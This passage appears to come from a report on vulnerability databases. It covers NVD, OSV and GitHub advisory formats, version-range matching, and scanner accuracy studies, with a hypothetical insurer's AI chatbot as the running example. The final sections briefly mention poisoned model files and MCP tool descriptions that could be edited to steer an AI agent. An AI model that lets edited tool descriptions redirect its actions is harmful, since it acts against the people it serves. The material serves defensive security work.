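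Many scanners missed the Ray flaw while attackers were using it. Leitschuh (2025), in *Google's OSV Fix Just Added 500+ New Advisories*, traced part of the problem to OSV, which marked disputed NVD records as withdrawn when it imported them. Tools that read OSV's feed therefore ignored those records. OSV's developers had wanted to avoid false alarms and had confused disputed records with rejected ones. Leitschuh raised the issue in August 2025, and OSV's correction restored more than 500 advisories. GitHub's advisory for the flaw had the same problem, and Leitschuh submitted a correction there too.

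CISA left the flaw out of its catalogue because it lists exploited flaws only when organisations have a clear action to take, and Anyscale had issued no patch. VulnCheck added the flaw to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities in August 2024.

OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) is now an active entry with a separate field that marks it as disputed, so each tool can apply its own rule for disputed entries. Pellworth could open a ticket and ask a person to read the supplier's objection.

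The version list is still a problem. OSV took versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 from the CPE names, but later versions also accept jobs without a login by design. A company that upgraded from 2.8.0 to 2.9.0 could see its ticket close while its server remained just as exposed. Since version 2.52.0, users have been able to turn on token authentication, which requires a secret key. Because this is optional, running 2.52.0 or later doesn't prove that a server is safe.

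A useful ticket for this flaw would include a check of whether outsiders can reach the cluster and whether token authentication is on. An import program opened Red Hat's ticket *CVE-2023-48022 ray* (2025) on 7 August 2025, more than 20 months after the CVE record appeared. The ticket listed the flaw as high severity, and its fixed-version field was empty.

### Proposed remedies

NIST agreed to all six of the inspectors' recommendations, which included a strategic plan for NVD, a date for clearing the backlog and coordination with CISA. *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, also calls for better coordination, along with modern infrastructure and work to regain users' trust. Just Security's *NIST Can't Keep Up. The Whole Digital Ecosystem Will Soon Feel It* focuses more on money, arguing that the United States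 underinvests in a database that thousands of organisations rely on. The inspectors' findings support both diagnoses. More money in 2024 might have shortened the gap between contracts, but it would not have stopped two agencies from duplicating each other's work.

On 12 August 2026, NIST published a request for information with 30 questions about modernising NVD, and accepted replies until 13 October. NIST wants a system that is "continuous, contextual, and automated" (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026). It asked which tasks AI could take over and which should remain under human review (TechInformed, *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*). It also asked whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are still sufficient (ANSI, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*, 2026).

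The question about product names matters most for automatic tickets. If AI tools wrote CPE lists faster, fewer records would lack one, but scanners would still have to match vendor and product names that developers never use when they install a package.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, replied jointly with the Software Safety Institute. In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek argue that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional vulnerability management, and propose four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE ecosystem. They had already published a plan for the CVE Program's next 25 years, *CVE at a Crossroads* (2025). Reform on that scale could improve records at their source, such as the Ray record in which MITRE left the product field empty, but many more organisations would have to agree to it than to a change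 at NIST.

CISA, which sponsors the CVE Program, published its own framework on 22 September 2026. The agency wants the program to move from a "Growth Era" to a "Quality Era" and divides quality into governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. For content, CISA suggests measuring the share of records that meet set criteria and how often CNAs correct a record after publication. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) noted that the framework sets no targets or deadlines.

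Security specialists interviewed for IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) welcomed the aim but doubted that the framework would achieve it. Cian Heasley of Acumen Cyber said there was nothing yet to measure CISA's progress against. Eylam Milner of Echo, itself a CNA, wanted clearer ownership and enforcement. Douglas McKee of Rapid7 pointed to the program's funding, which almost ran out in April 2025 before CISA extended MITRE's contract for 11 months. CISA has ruled out private funding because it would make the CVE list less of a public good, but it will consider ways to diversify the funding.

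McKee also advises companies to stop treating any single database as complete and to combine several feeds. For Pellworth's Python packages, the obvious additions are GitHub's advisories and OSV, which don't depend on NIST to write a CPE list.

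## OSV and GitHub advisories: package names and version ranges

GitHub's advisories and OSV don't need a CPE name from NIST, but somebody still has to match each flaw to a package and work out which versions contain it. A wrong version range can make a tool close a ticket for software that is still vulnerable.

### The format and the database

"OSV" can mean a file format or a database. The Open Source Vulnerability format defines how to write an advisory as a JSON file. OSV.dev, which Google runs, is a database that collects advisories in this format and lets programs search or download them.

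*Open Source Vulnerability format* (Chang and Cox, 2026) defines only the fields that databases need to share. Each database can put anything else in blocks called `database_specific` and `ecosystem_specific`, which other people's tools may not be able to interpret. A working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains the specification.

An organisation can use the OSV format without OSV.dev. OpenSSF's *OSV Schema* lists GitHub, the Python and Rust advisory databases and several Linux distributions among those that publish advisories in it. OSV.dev copies their files and also converts records from sources that don't use the format, including the CVE list and Debian's security tracker.

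Knowing where an error in a record began shows who has to correct it. If a package name is wrong in GitHub's file, GitHub has to correct it, because OSV.dev only copies it. OSV.dev had to correct the disputed Ray record, because a conversion error had marked it as withdrawn and scanners ignored it.

### The fields of an OSV record

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `id` | an identifier that begins with the database's prefix, such as GHSA or PYSEC |
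| `modified` | the time of the last change |
| `withdrawn` | the time when the publisher withdrew the record; absent if the record is still valid |
| `aliases` | identifiers of the same flaw in other databases |
| `upstream` | identifiers of flaws in the original software that this record covers |
| `related` | identifiers of similar flaws |
| `severity` | a rating, usually under CVSS |
| `affected` | the packages and versions that contain the flaw |

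The OSV format requires only `id`, `modified` and, in current versions, the format's version number, so a valid record can lack all the package and version data a scanner needs to make a match.

If two copies of a record have the same `id`, the one with the later `modified` time takes precedence. Pellworth's tool can use the `modified` field to fetch whatever has changed since the previous night, including corrections to old records.

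Two records are aliases only if the flaws they describe affect every piece of software in the same way and the same patch fixes both. CVE-2025-68664 and GitHub's advisory for the December 2025 flaw in langchain-core meet this test. Aliases work in both directions, and if A is an alias of B and B is an alias of C, then A is an alias of C. One wrong alias can therefore join two unrelated groups of records, and a tool that opens one ticket per group could then hide a flaw.

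Linux distributions need the `upstream` field because they often copy a security fix into an older version of a program instead of adopting the newer version. Suppose a library has a flaw in version 1.2, and Ubuntu adds the fix to its own copy of 1.2. The original 1.2 is still vulnerable but Ubuntu's copy is not, so the record for the original and Ubuntu's record can't be aliases. One Ubuntu notice may also cover several CVE IDs. *Supporting the upstream field in OSV* (Lowe and Gong, 2025) explains that Google's osv-scanner uses the field to show only the distribution's notice and group the CVE IDs under it.

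The `related` field is for looser connections than aliases. The two langchain-core flaws that GitHub reviewed in December 2025 and May 2026 could be related, but they aren't aliases because they have different fixes.

The `severity` field normally contains a CVSS vector, which is a string of coded metric values. To display a score such as 8.2, a tool has to calculate it from the vector. The format has no standard field for CWE labels, so GitHub stores them in `database_specific`.

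Inside `affected`, a package needs both an ecosystem and a name, because different software can have the same name. For example, the zlib packages on PyPI and npm, the main index of JavaScript packages, are different. PyPI names must also be in a standard form, so `LangChain_Core` becomes `langchain-core`. A record can include a package URL, but without the version, because version information goes elsewhere in `affected`.

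### Testing a version

A record can list affected versions individually, as ranges, or both. A range consists of events. An "introduced" event marks the version where the flaw began, and a value of "0" starts the range at the earliest version. A "fixed" event marks the first safe version, while "last_affected" marks the last version known to be vulnerable.

Each range has a type that determines how to put versions in order:

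| Range type | Versions | What a tool needs to compare them |
|---|---|---|
| SEMVER | numbers such as 1.4.2 that follow the Semantic Versioning standard | only the standard |
| ECOSYSTEM | whatever the package index allows | the index's own rules, or a full list of affected versions |
| GIT | hashes that identify saved changes to the code | the history of the code repository |

The Go vulnerability database uses only SEMVER ranges (Go, 2023). Python packages need ECOSYSTEM ranges because PyPI accepts versions such as 0.5.1rc0, a test release whose format doesn't follow the Semantic Versioning standard. A tool also can't sort versions as text, because it would put 0.5.10 before 0.5.9.

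A GIT range is the hardest to use because commit hashes have no visible order. The tool has to trace the repository's history to tell whether one commit came before another. If developers copy a fix to several branches, the record must list every copy, or the tool will report fixed branches as vulnerable.

Chang and Cox's test works as follows, leaving out a fourth event, "limit", which is mainly useful for GIT ranges:

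```text
is_affected(package, version, record):
    for each entry in record.affected that names this package:
        if version is in entry.versions:
            return true
        for each range in entry.ranges:
            vulnerable = false
            for each event in the range, in version order:
                if event is "introduced" and version >= event.version:
                    vulnerable = true
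                if event is "fixed" and version >= event.version:
                    vulnerable = false
                if event is "last_affected" and version > event.version:
                    vulnerable = false
            if vulnerable:
                return true
    return false
```

Take a package whose maintainers fixed a flaw in 1.4.2 but had not yet fixed the 2.x series when the advisory came out. At that time, the latest release was 2.0.6. The record has two ranges because a single range may not contain both "fixed" and "last_affected":

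```json
"ranges": [
  { "type": "SEMVER",
    "events": [ {"introduced": "0"}, {"fixed": "1.4.2"} ] },
  { "type": "SEMVER",
    "events": [ {"introduced": "2.0.0"}, {"last_affected": "2.0.6"} ] }
]
```

The test gives these results for three versions:

| Installed version | Range from 0 | Range from 2.0.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4.2 | safe, because it equals the fixed version | safe, because it is below 2.0.0 | not affected |
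| 2.0.6 | safe, because it is above 1.4.2 | vulnerable, because it is not above 2.0.6 | affected |
| 2.0.7 | safe, because it is above 1.4.2 | safe, because it is above 2.0.6 | not affected |

For 2.0.7, the "introduced" event in the second range sets `vulnerable` to true. The "last_affected" event then sets it back to false, because 2.0.7 is higher than 2.0.6.

The scanner treats versions 1.4.2 and 2.0.7 as unaffected, but only 1.4.2 had been identified as containing the fix. Nobody had examined 2.0.7, which did not exist when the record was written. The maintainers might release it a week later to correct a spelling mistake in a menu. If Pellworth installed it, the scanner would stop reporting the flaw and the ticket could close, although the vulnerable code had not changed. Chang and Cox warn about such missed flaws and strongly prefer "fixed" whenever a record's author knows the fixed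 version.

Leaving the range open has the opposite problem. Some of GitHub's files have listed only the "introduced" event and put "<= 2.0.6" in `database_specific`, which the test doesn't read. Version 2.0.7 then counts as affected, but so does a later release that contains the fix, until somebody updates the record.

A false alarm is usually less harmful here because a person can check the ticket and find the fix. A tool could handle "last_affected" more carefully by labelling any higher version "no confirmed fix" and leaving the ticket open for a person to review. That would create extra work for flaws that maintainers had quietly fixed, but Pellworth would know which results rested on an assumption.

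### How GitHub's advisories reach OSV.dev

Some entries in the GitHub Advisory Database come from advisories that maintainers write in their own projects, as LangChain's maintainers did. The unreviewed advisories it imports from NVD usually have no package name or version range that a scanner can use.

When GitHub's staff review an advisory, they check that it concerns a package in an ecosystem GitHub supports and add the package's name and affected versions. "Reviewed" doesn't mean that GitHub has reproduced the attack or tested every version in the range.

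GitHub publishes its database through an API and as a public collection of OSV files, with reviewed and unreviewed advisories in separate folders. OSV.dev's *GHSA-3xq5-x4fj-rff7* (2025), for example, lists a file in the `github-reviewed` folder as its source. A flaw can therefore be public for some time before OSV.dev has a GitHub entry that matches Pellworth's SBOM.

The files lack some advisories that the API provides. Syed (2026), in *Never Emitted*, looked for the files of 309 reviewed advisories from the API and found none for seven. For six of those seven, the CVE Program's own service also returned no record for the CVE ID. The other, for CVE-2024-21548, had been in the API since December 2024, but Syed could not find its file anywhere in the collection. A company that relied only on the files would miss such an advisory, though this 2% gap is small compared with the number of NVD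 records without a CPE list.

### CVE records without a package name

OSV.dev also converts CVE records directly. For years it depended on NVD for CPE names and links to code, so delays at NVD also delayed OSV.dev. In August 2026, the OSV.dev team announced that it now reads the CVE Program's list as well. CNAs often include version ranges and links to the fix when they publish a record, and OSV.dev can use these immediately.

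According to *Faster, Cleaner CVE Data* (Lowe, 2026), OSV.dev converts a CVE record only if it can identify an open-source code repository and find the affected versions or changes in it, so closed-source software is left out. When the CVE list and NVD disagree, OSV.dev uses an exact fix or a range with a definite end over an open-ended range. It also records where it got the versions, so a person can check a strange result.

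The conversion doesn't determine the package's name on PyPI or npm, because CVE records don't reliably contain it. OSV.dev gets package names from GitHub's advisories and from specialised databases such as PyPI's. A scanner that has the Git version of a project Pellworth uses may be able to match it to the converted CVE record. A scanner that reads `pkg:pypi/langchain-core@1.2.3` in an SBOM can match the flaw only if GitHub's or PyPI's database links it to that package.

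The new import route therefore helps most when a company uses software straight from its code repository. For ordinary Python packages, Pellworth now depends less on NIST and more on the people who review advisories at GitHub and maintain PyPI's database.

### Credits that GitHub's files omit

The OSV format has a `credits` field for the people who found, reported or fixed a flaw. GitHub collects these names, asks each person to accept the credit, and shows it on the advisory's web page. Syed's main question was whether the names also appear in the files that programs read.

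All 309 advisories in Syed's sample, which came from six short periods between June 2024 and August 2026, credited somebody. None of the 302 OSV files that Syed found contained credits. GitHub had assigned the CVE IDs for 238 of the advisories, and none of those CVE records contained credits, although all included a severity score and a weakness class. All three fields are optional in a CVE record.

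The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a much smaller CNA than GitHub, used free software to include credits in all 18 of its records in the sample, so the CVE format was not the obstacle. A GitHub employee said in March 2023 that credits were left out because adding them to the files would have made the project "2-3x as much work". GitHub intended to return to the problem, but the request for the missing field was still open in August 2026.

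Syed also counted credits in 4,889 published CVE records from all CNAs and found them in 47%. That figure is less certain than the result for GitHub because Syed describes the period as two weeks but dates it from 1 June to 14 August. CNAs published an average of more than 250 records a day up to mid-September, so a complete count for those eleven weeks should have found about 19,000. The sample probably covers only part of the stated period. None of the 570 GitHub records in this sample had credits, which matches the result from the other sample.

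Credits can also disappear at NVD, which has no field for them. Syed traced 43 CVE records with credits and found none of the names in NVD's copies. Syed, who has been credited in CVE records, acknowledges a personal interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat the measurements with the published data.

The missing credit matters more to researchers, who often work for recognition, than to Pellworth, whose scanner can still match the package and version. It could matter during triage if the chatbot team wanted to know whether the supplier or an outsider had found a flaw. GitHub leaves the credit field out of every file, so the team can't infer anything from its absence, and someone has to open the advisory's web page.

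### Libraries, model files and hosted models

An OSV record must take each ecosystem name from a fixed list. pkg.go.dev's *osvconstants* (2026) reproduces the list for version 1.7.5 of the format as of April 2026. Its 48 ecosystems are mostly package indexes and Linux distributions, and none is a registry of AI models such as Hugging Face. OSV.dev was using version 1.9.2 by October, so the list may have grown since. It had gained Azure Linux and TuxCare since January, and anyone can propose an addition.

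The format therefore suits some parts of an AI system much better than others:

| Component | Name in an OSV record | Version in an OSV record |
|---|---|---|
| langchain-core | ecosystem `PyPI`, package `langchain-core` | a range or list of releases |
| A model file on Hugging Face | no ecosystem on the list; possibly the address of its Git repository | Git hashes |
| A hosted model without public versions | none | none |

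A Python library is easy to describe, whether or not it involves AI. So is an AI coding assistant that runs as a Visual Studio Code extension, because the list of ecosystems includes one for those extensions. The record can identify the vulnerable code, but if an attack works only when the library is connected to a particular model, that condition can only go in the description or a free-form block.

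A model file is harder to identify in an OSV record than a software package. The package URL standard has a type for Hugging Face, but an OSV record can't use a package URL in place of an ecosystem and a name. Hugging Face keeps models in Git repositories, so if somebody replaced a model's file with a poisoned one, a record could use a GIT range to mark the commits that introduced and removed the poisoned file.

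A scanner could match such a record only if Pellworth's inventory contained the model's repository and the exact hash. Many inventories list only a model's name or leave models out. Someone would also have to publish the record, and none of the roughly 40 databases named in the specification specialises in models.

A record for a model that runs on a provider's servers would have no ecosystem, code repository or public version to use. An author could invent a package and list every version as affected, but tools would keep reporting the model as affected after the provider fixed it. A dated name such as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 is more useful because the format allows a plain list of versions, which a tool can check without putting them in order. The list of ecosystems would still need an entry for the provider, and the provider would have to keep the model behind each dated name unchanged.

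### One DB-GPT flaw across the databases

DB-GPT is an open-source framework for building AI applications that answer questions about a company's data. In version 0.6.0, an attacker could, without logging in, delete any file on the server that the application could delete. The attacker sent a request to delete an uploaded file but replaced the file's name with the path to another file, which is a form of path traversal.

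A researcher reported the flaw through huntr, which assigned CVE-2024-10830 and published the CVE record in March 2025. Huntr no longer guarantees access to the report, but the other databases preserve its identifier and the CVE record's contents. OSV.dev's *CVE-2024-10830* (2025) was converted from that record, and GitHub's *GHSA-8PWP-PHCG-H36G* (2025) adds a package name. CVELogic's *CVE-2024-10830* reproduces NVD's product name, and AVID (2026) covers the flaw in report AVID-2026-R0010.

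| Database | Identifier | Affected versions | Severity | Fix | Dates (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| huntr and the CVE list | huntr report `26adf08a…`; CVE-2024-10830 | 0.6.0, in the description | 8.2 | none listed | published 20 March 2025, 10:11 |
| NVD | CVE-2024-10830 | 0.6.0, under the CPE name `dbgpt:db-gpt` | 8.2 | none listed | published 20 March 2025, 10:15 |
| GitHub | GHSA-8pwp-phcg-h36g | PyPI package `dbgpt`, from 0 to 0.6.0 | high (8.2) | none listed | published 20 March 2025, 12:32; reviewed 21 March, 16:25 |
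| OSV.dev | CVE-2024-10830 | one Git version, tagged 0.6.0 | 8.2 | none listed | published 20 March 2025; changed 28 October 2026 |
| AVID | AVID-2026-R0010 | 0.6.0, in the description | 8.2 | none listed | "reported" 20 March 2025; added in 2026 |

The databases agree on the severity because they all copied the same CVSS vector, so their agreement doesn't make the rating more reliable. The researcher's name may appear only in huntr's report, since OSV.dev's and GitHub's files contain no credits, AVID left its credit field blank, and NVD has no credit field.

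GitHub published its advisory within two and a half hours of the CVE record, but its staff did not review it until 28 hours after that. If Pellworth used DB-GPT and relied on a tool that read only reviewed advisories, it would not have received this one until the afternoon of 21 March.

OSV.dev lists PYSEC-2026-1291, from PyPI's database, as another alias. The neighbouring entry, PYSEC-2026-1290, covers a different DB-GPT flaw and was not added to that database until 7 July 2026. For a Python package like this one, GitHub can be the only source of a usable package name for more than a year.

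The databases disagree about the affected versions. The CVE description mentions only 0.6.0, and the range in OSV.dev's conversion covers only that version. OSV.dev took the version from a CPE name, so it still relies partly on CPE names even though it reads the CVE list directly. GitHub's range also includes every earlier release, although its advisory gives no evidence that anybody tested them.

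PyPI complicates this further because it does not appear to have a release numbered 0.6.0. OSV.dev's *PYSEC-2026-1290* (2026) has the same range as GitHub's advisory, from 0 to 0.6.0, but its list of affected releases stops at 0.5.10. OSV.dev's *PYSEC-2026-325* (2026), about yet another DB-GPT flaw, includes releases from 0.6.1 onwards but not 0.6.0. The result of a scan therefore depends on how Pellworth installed the software:

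| Installed software | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `dbgpt` 0.5.10 from PyPI | GitHub's advisory | GitHub includes all earlier releases |
| DB-GPT 0.6.0 from its Git repository | OSV.dev's converted CVE record | the Git version is the same |
| `dbgpt` 0.6.1 from PyPI | none | 0.6.1 is above the last version known to be affected |

The ticket for 0.5.10 could be a false alarm if the vulnerable function did not exist before 0.6.0. The clean result for 0.6.1 is more worrying, because no database lists a fix. The description of PYSEC-2026-325, a flaw that lets strangers run database commands without permission, also mentions only version 0.6.0, but that flaw affected later releases until the maintainers fixed it in 0.7.1.

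The file-deletion flaw may also still be in 0.6.1, or the maintainers may have removed it without announcing the fix. Pellworth's team would have to check how the installed version handles a request to delete a file. Until then, it should block outside access to the deletion function and keep the ticket open, even though the scanner found nothing.

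## Matching advisories to installed software

A scanner can miss a flaw even when the advisory is correct, because it may not recognise the software on Pellworth's servers. It can also report a flaw that the installed copy doesn't have. Either mistake can arise at any step between the inventory and the finding.

### The steps of a match

Suppose Pellworth's older claims system runs on Java and uses Log4j, a library that records what a program does. Log4j had a flaw called Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228), which let an attacker run code on a server without an account. A scanner that works as Mandl and Mandl describe would find it like this:

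| Step | Result for Log4j |
|---|---|
| Build the inventory | the file `log4j-core-2.14.1.jar` |
| Normalise the name | package `org.apache.logging.log4j:log4j-core`, version 2.14.1 |
| Find candidate records | advisories that list this package |
| Resolve aliases | GitHub's advisory and CVE-2021-44228 describe the same flaw |
| Compare versions | 2.14.1 is in the affected range |
| Record a finding | this copy of log4j-core has the Log4Shell flaw |

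### Building the inventory

Developers usually use a project file to list the packages they want, often with a range of acceptable versions. A lock file lists the exact version the package manager chose for every package, including those that other packages need. A scanner that reads only the project file may miss a package such as langchain-core or have to guess its version.

*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) studied 2,414 open-source projects in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP. Syft and Trivy, two open-source tools that make SBOMs, both listed exactly the packages and versions in each lock file they were given. Earlier studies that used project files had found large differences between tools. The 2025 study checked the tools' output against the same lock files, so it doesn't establish that the lock files matched the installed software.

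Only 23 of the 243 Python projects in the sample had a lock file. Zhou and colleagues could generate one for just 42 of the other 220 (19.1%), compared with 96.4% for Rust. They tried only one package manager, Poetry, and expect that alternatives such as uv would work for the projects that failed. Pellworth could also avoid the problem by listing the packages actually installed on the server.

Both tools produced an empty SBOM from npm's lock file, although they are supposed to support it. A scanner would find no flaws in an empty inventory, even if the software were unsafe.

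### Names and candidate records

Mandl and Mandl give three names for the same Log4j component:

| Where the name appears | Name |
|---|---|
| File on the server | `log4j-core-2.14.1.jar` |
| Maven, a package system for Java | `org.apache.logging.log4j:log4j-core:2.14.1` |
| CPE | `cpe:2.3:a:apache:log4j:2.14.1:*:*:*:*:*:*:*` |

If the scanner can't connect the file to either of the other names, it misses Log4Shell. The file name doesn't identify the publisher, so a scanner that relied on it could also confuse two projects with the same name. The CPE product is just "log4j", so loose matching could report the flaw in another package from the Log4j project. Renamed projects and forks (separate versions that other developers maintain) cause similar errors, because the advisory may list only the original name.

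The scanner also has to be able to use the identifier in the SBOM. Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners*, gave seven scanners 16 small SBOMs, each designed to test one difficulty. In three of the tests, the scanners had to find a known flaw from incomplete information:

| Information in the SBOM | Found the flaw | Gave a warning | Failed silently |
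|---|---|---|---|
| CPE name only | Dependency-Track | Snyk | Bomber, dep-scan, FOSSA, Grype, Vulert |
| Package URL without a version | Bomber, FOSSA, Vulert; also dep-scan and Grype if another field gave the version | none | Dependency-Track, Snyk |
| Neither CPE name nor package URL | dep-scan | Grype, Snyk | Bomber, Dependency-Track, FOSSA, Vulert |

FOSSA displayed the CPE name but did not use it to search for flaws, so users could easily have thought it had checked the component. Grype and dep-scan ignored the version in a package URL and read it only from a separate field that is optional in the SBOM format.

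These differences arise partly because the package URL standard defines how to write a name but not how to match one. If the version is missing, the standard allows a scanner either to report every flaw the package has ever had or to skip the package. Rosso and colleagues deliberately chose unusual cases, and some suppliers corrected their tools after hearing the results, so the table is a poor guide to which scanner is best today. Pellworth could still copy the method by adding a package with a known flaw to a test SBOM and checking that a ticket appears.

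Once the scanner has a usable name, it searches its databases for records that list that name, so it misses any record that lacks a CPE name or package name.

### Aliases and versions

An advisory's aliases can change after a scanner has used them. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) reports that OSV first linked PYSEC-2023-175, a record for the Python image library Pillow, to CVE-2023-4863 and later to CVE-2023-5129. A scanner that groups records by CVE ID could therefore count one flaw as two if it ran before and after the change.

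The version comparison can go wrong even with the right record. When a Linux distribution has copied a fix into an older version, a scanner that compares only version numbers will report a flaw that is no longer there. If the scanner applied the distribution's advisory to the original developers' copy of that version, which lacks the fix, it would miss a real flaw.

Scanners can match pre-release versions incorrectly. Under the Semantic Versioning standard, the test release 1.4.0-alpha.1 comes before 1.4.0. An advisory that lists every version before 1.4.0 as affected therefore includes the test release, even if that release already contains the fix. Some scanners ignore pre-releases unless the advisory names them, so they miss vulnerable ones that it doesn't name. Two scanners can therefore give different results for the same advisory and installed version.

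Settings can also remove a finding at the last step. FOSSA, for example, reports only high and critical flaws by default. A reported finding shows only that the component and version match an advisory, and the application may never run the vulnerable code.

### A test of five tools

On 28 March 2026, Mandl and colleagues tested how well five tools matched known flaws to exact package versions. They took 1,000 entries from OSV, 250 for each of the Maven, npm, PyPI and NuGet (Microsoft .NET) ecosystems. Each entry links one version of a package to one flaw.

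They gave the same SBOMs to Trivy, Snyk (a commercial scanner) and Dependency-Track (an open-source SBOM management platform). They also looked up the same package versions in the GitHub Advisory Database and in OSS Index, Sonatype's advisory service. Because every tool received exact names and versions, differences in building the inventory could not affect the results. The team ran each tool twice, with identical results, and rebuilt the list of OSV entries afterwards to check that it had not changed during the test.

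They calculated two measures. Recall is the share of the OSV entries that a tool found, and overlap is the share of a tool's reports that were among the OSV entries:

recall = found ÷ (found + missed)

overlap = found ÷ (found + extra)

"Extra" reports matched none of the chosen OSV entries. Trivy found 961 of the 1,000 entries, so its recall was 0.96.

| Tool | Found | Missed | Extra | Recall | Overlap |
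|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trivy | 961 | 39 | 326 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GitHub Advisory Database | 948 | 52 | 931 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Dependency-Track | 907 | 93 | 322 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Snyk | 902 | 98 | 496 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| OSS Index | 614 | 386 | 237 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

The overlap figures are averages of the four ecosystems' results. Applying the formula to the total counts gives slightly lower values of 0.75 for Trivy, 0.50 for GitHub and 0.72 for OSS Index, so OSS Index no longer has the highest overlap.

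Mandl and colleagues describe a sample of 430 components, but their average of about 12 entries per component implies only about 83 packages, so the 430 are probably package versions. One npm package also accounts for 200 of the 250 npm entries. OSS Index missed 171 npm entries, and at least 121 of those must concern that package, so its low recall depends heavily on how it handles that one package.

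The differences in recall between Trivy and GitHub, and between Dependency-Track and Snyk, were not statistically significant. The other differences were significant, but the test assumes independent entries, and these were not independent because many concern the same package.

The tools often missed different entries. By the team's pairwise counts, GitHub's database had 35 of the 39 entries that Trivy missed, so a company using both would have missed four of the 1,000 in this sample. Trivy and Snyk together would have missed three. However, using a second source would also have given staff more extra reports to check.

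### Results for Python packages

The PyPI results matter most to Pellworth's chatbot team, because many AI libraries, including langchain-core, are on PyPI:

| Tool | Found | Missed | Extra | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Snyk | 237 | 13 | 119 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Trivy | 234 | 16 | 90 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| GitHub Advisory Database | 215 | 35 | 320 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| OSS Index | 195 | 55 | 172 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
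| Dependency-Track | 172 | 78 | 89 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Dependency-Track had perfect recall for Maven and npm but missed almost a third of the 250 PyPI entries. Part of the reason may be that 47 of those entries had no usable link to a CVE ID, which puts tools that depend on CVE IDs at a disadvantage. Even if Dependency-Track missed all 47, this would not explain the other 31 misses.

GitHub's recall was also lower for Python than for the other ecosystems. OSV takes some Python records from PyPI's own database, and GitHub may have no equivalent for some of them. Pellworth's scanner reads GitHub's advisories, so adding a second source would be worth the effort for its Python software.

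The PyPI entries come from about 33 packages, including the machine-learning framework Keras and general tools such as requests, which fetches web pages. Mandl and colleagues give no separate results for AI libraries.

### Extra reports that may be correct

The whole test used OSV as its reference, so a report of a real flaw counted as a false positive if OSV didn't list the flaw. Some of Snyk's 496 extra reports could describe real flaws missing from OSV, because Snyk has its own database.

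An extra report could even concern a flaw that OSV lists, because the team kept only some of OSV's records for each package version. When they repeated the test on 10 April, the selection process replaced 20 entries about one flaw in vite, a tool for building websites, with 20 about a newer flaw, although OSV still listed the older one. Trivy, Snyk and Dependency-Track each gained 20 "false positives" for npm, probably because they correctly continued to report the older flaw.

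A low overlap is therefore weak evidence that a tool gives false alarms. GitHub's 931 extra reports might include many mistakes or few, and somebody would have to check a sample by hand to find out.

Recall is also limited, because a flaw that OSV doesn't list can't be counted as missed. The test also favours tools that share OSV's sources. Mandl and colleagues consider this bias small because, they say, only Dependency-Track could have used OSV data directly, and they had turned that option off. But their tool overview lists OSV among Trivy's main sources, and OSV copies GitHub's advisories, so the high recall of Trivy and GitHub may partly reflect shared data.

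### Why results change

In the April repeat, the number of entries found by OSS Index rose from 614 to 636 in 13 days, and the number found by Trivy rose from 961 to 978. Ten of Trivy's 17 additional matches were for Maven, whose OSV entries had not changed, so Trivy's own data or matching rules must have changed.

Zhou and colleagues found much smaller differences between Trivy and Grype, another open-source scanner, when each used an accurate SBOM. Grype reported 2,864 flaws in the Rust projects and Trivy 2,858. For Python, however, Grype reported 148 and Trivy 109. The SBOMs listed the same packages, so the difference must have come from the scanners' databases or how they matched the records.

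Mandl and Mandl conclude that some disagreement is normal and recommend recording which databases a scan used and when. If a finding disappears from Pellworth's list overnight, this record would help staff tell whether somebody upgraded the software or a database changed.

### Parts of an AI system that inventories miss

Mandl and colleagues gave each tool a complete list of packages. Pellworth would find it hard to make such a list for its chatbot, partly because Python packages often contain copies of other projects' code. Pip, the Python package manager, normally installs ready-built packages called wheels. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) explains that a tool called auditwheel copies outside libraries, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, into wheels. An inventory of Python packages won't list that copy of OpenSSL, and updating OpenSSL on the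 server won't update it. Maintainers who include a library in their package become responsible for updating it, so Pellworth has to wait for them to release a new wheel.

Developers also paste code from other projects. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) suggests listing pasted code as if it were a fork of the original project, which gives a scanner a name to match.

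A container image holds an application and the operating-system files it needs. If Pellworth makes an SBOM from the chatbot's source code, it will list langchain-core but not the Linux libraries in the image. An SBOM made from the finished image can list both. CISA wants SBOMs to include the stage of the software's life at which they were made, and to list copies of a component separately if their details differ. Separate entries matter if an image contains two copies of a library, one from a Linux distribution with a copied fix and one from elsewhere without it.

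An SBOM may not list model files, because the guidance allows it to leave out files that are not code. Whoever writes the SBOM could omit a pickle file on those grounds, even though loading it can run instructions. Yet CISA also says a company should be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect it if its SBOM doesn't list the affected component. For model files, that conclusion is safe only if the SBOM covers them.

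Plug-ins are difficult for a different reason. Many AI agents connect to outside tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An SBOM can list such a server's package and version, but the model also reads the server's descriptions of its tools. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that these descriptions directly affect which tools the agent uses and how. A server's operator could change the agent's behaviour by editing a description, without changing the version in Pellworth's SBOM.

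*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "agent bill of materials" that would also list permissions, model weights and the instructions given to the model. It has no standard or working tool yet.

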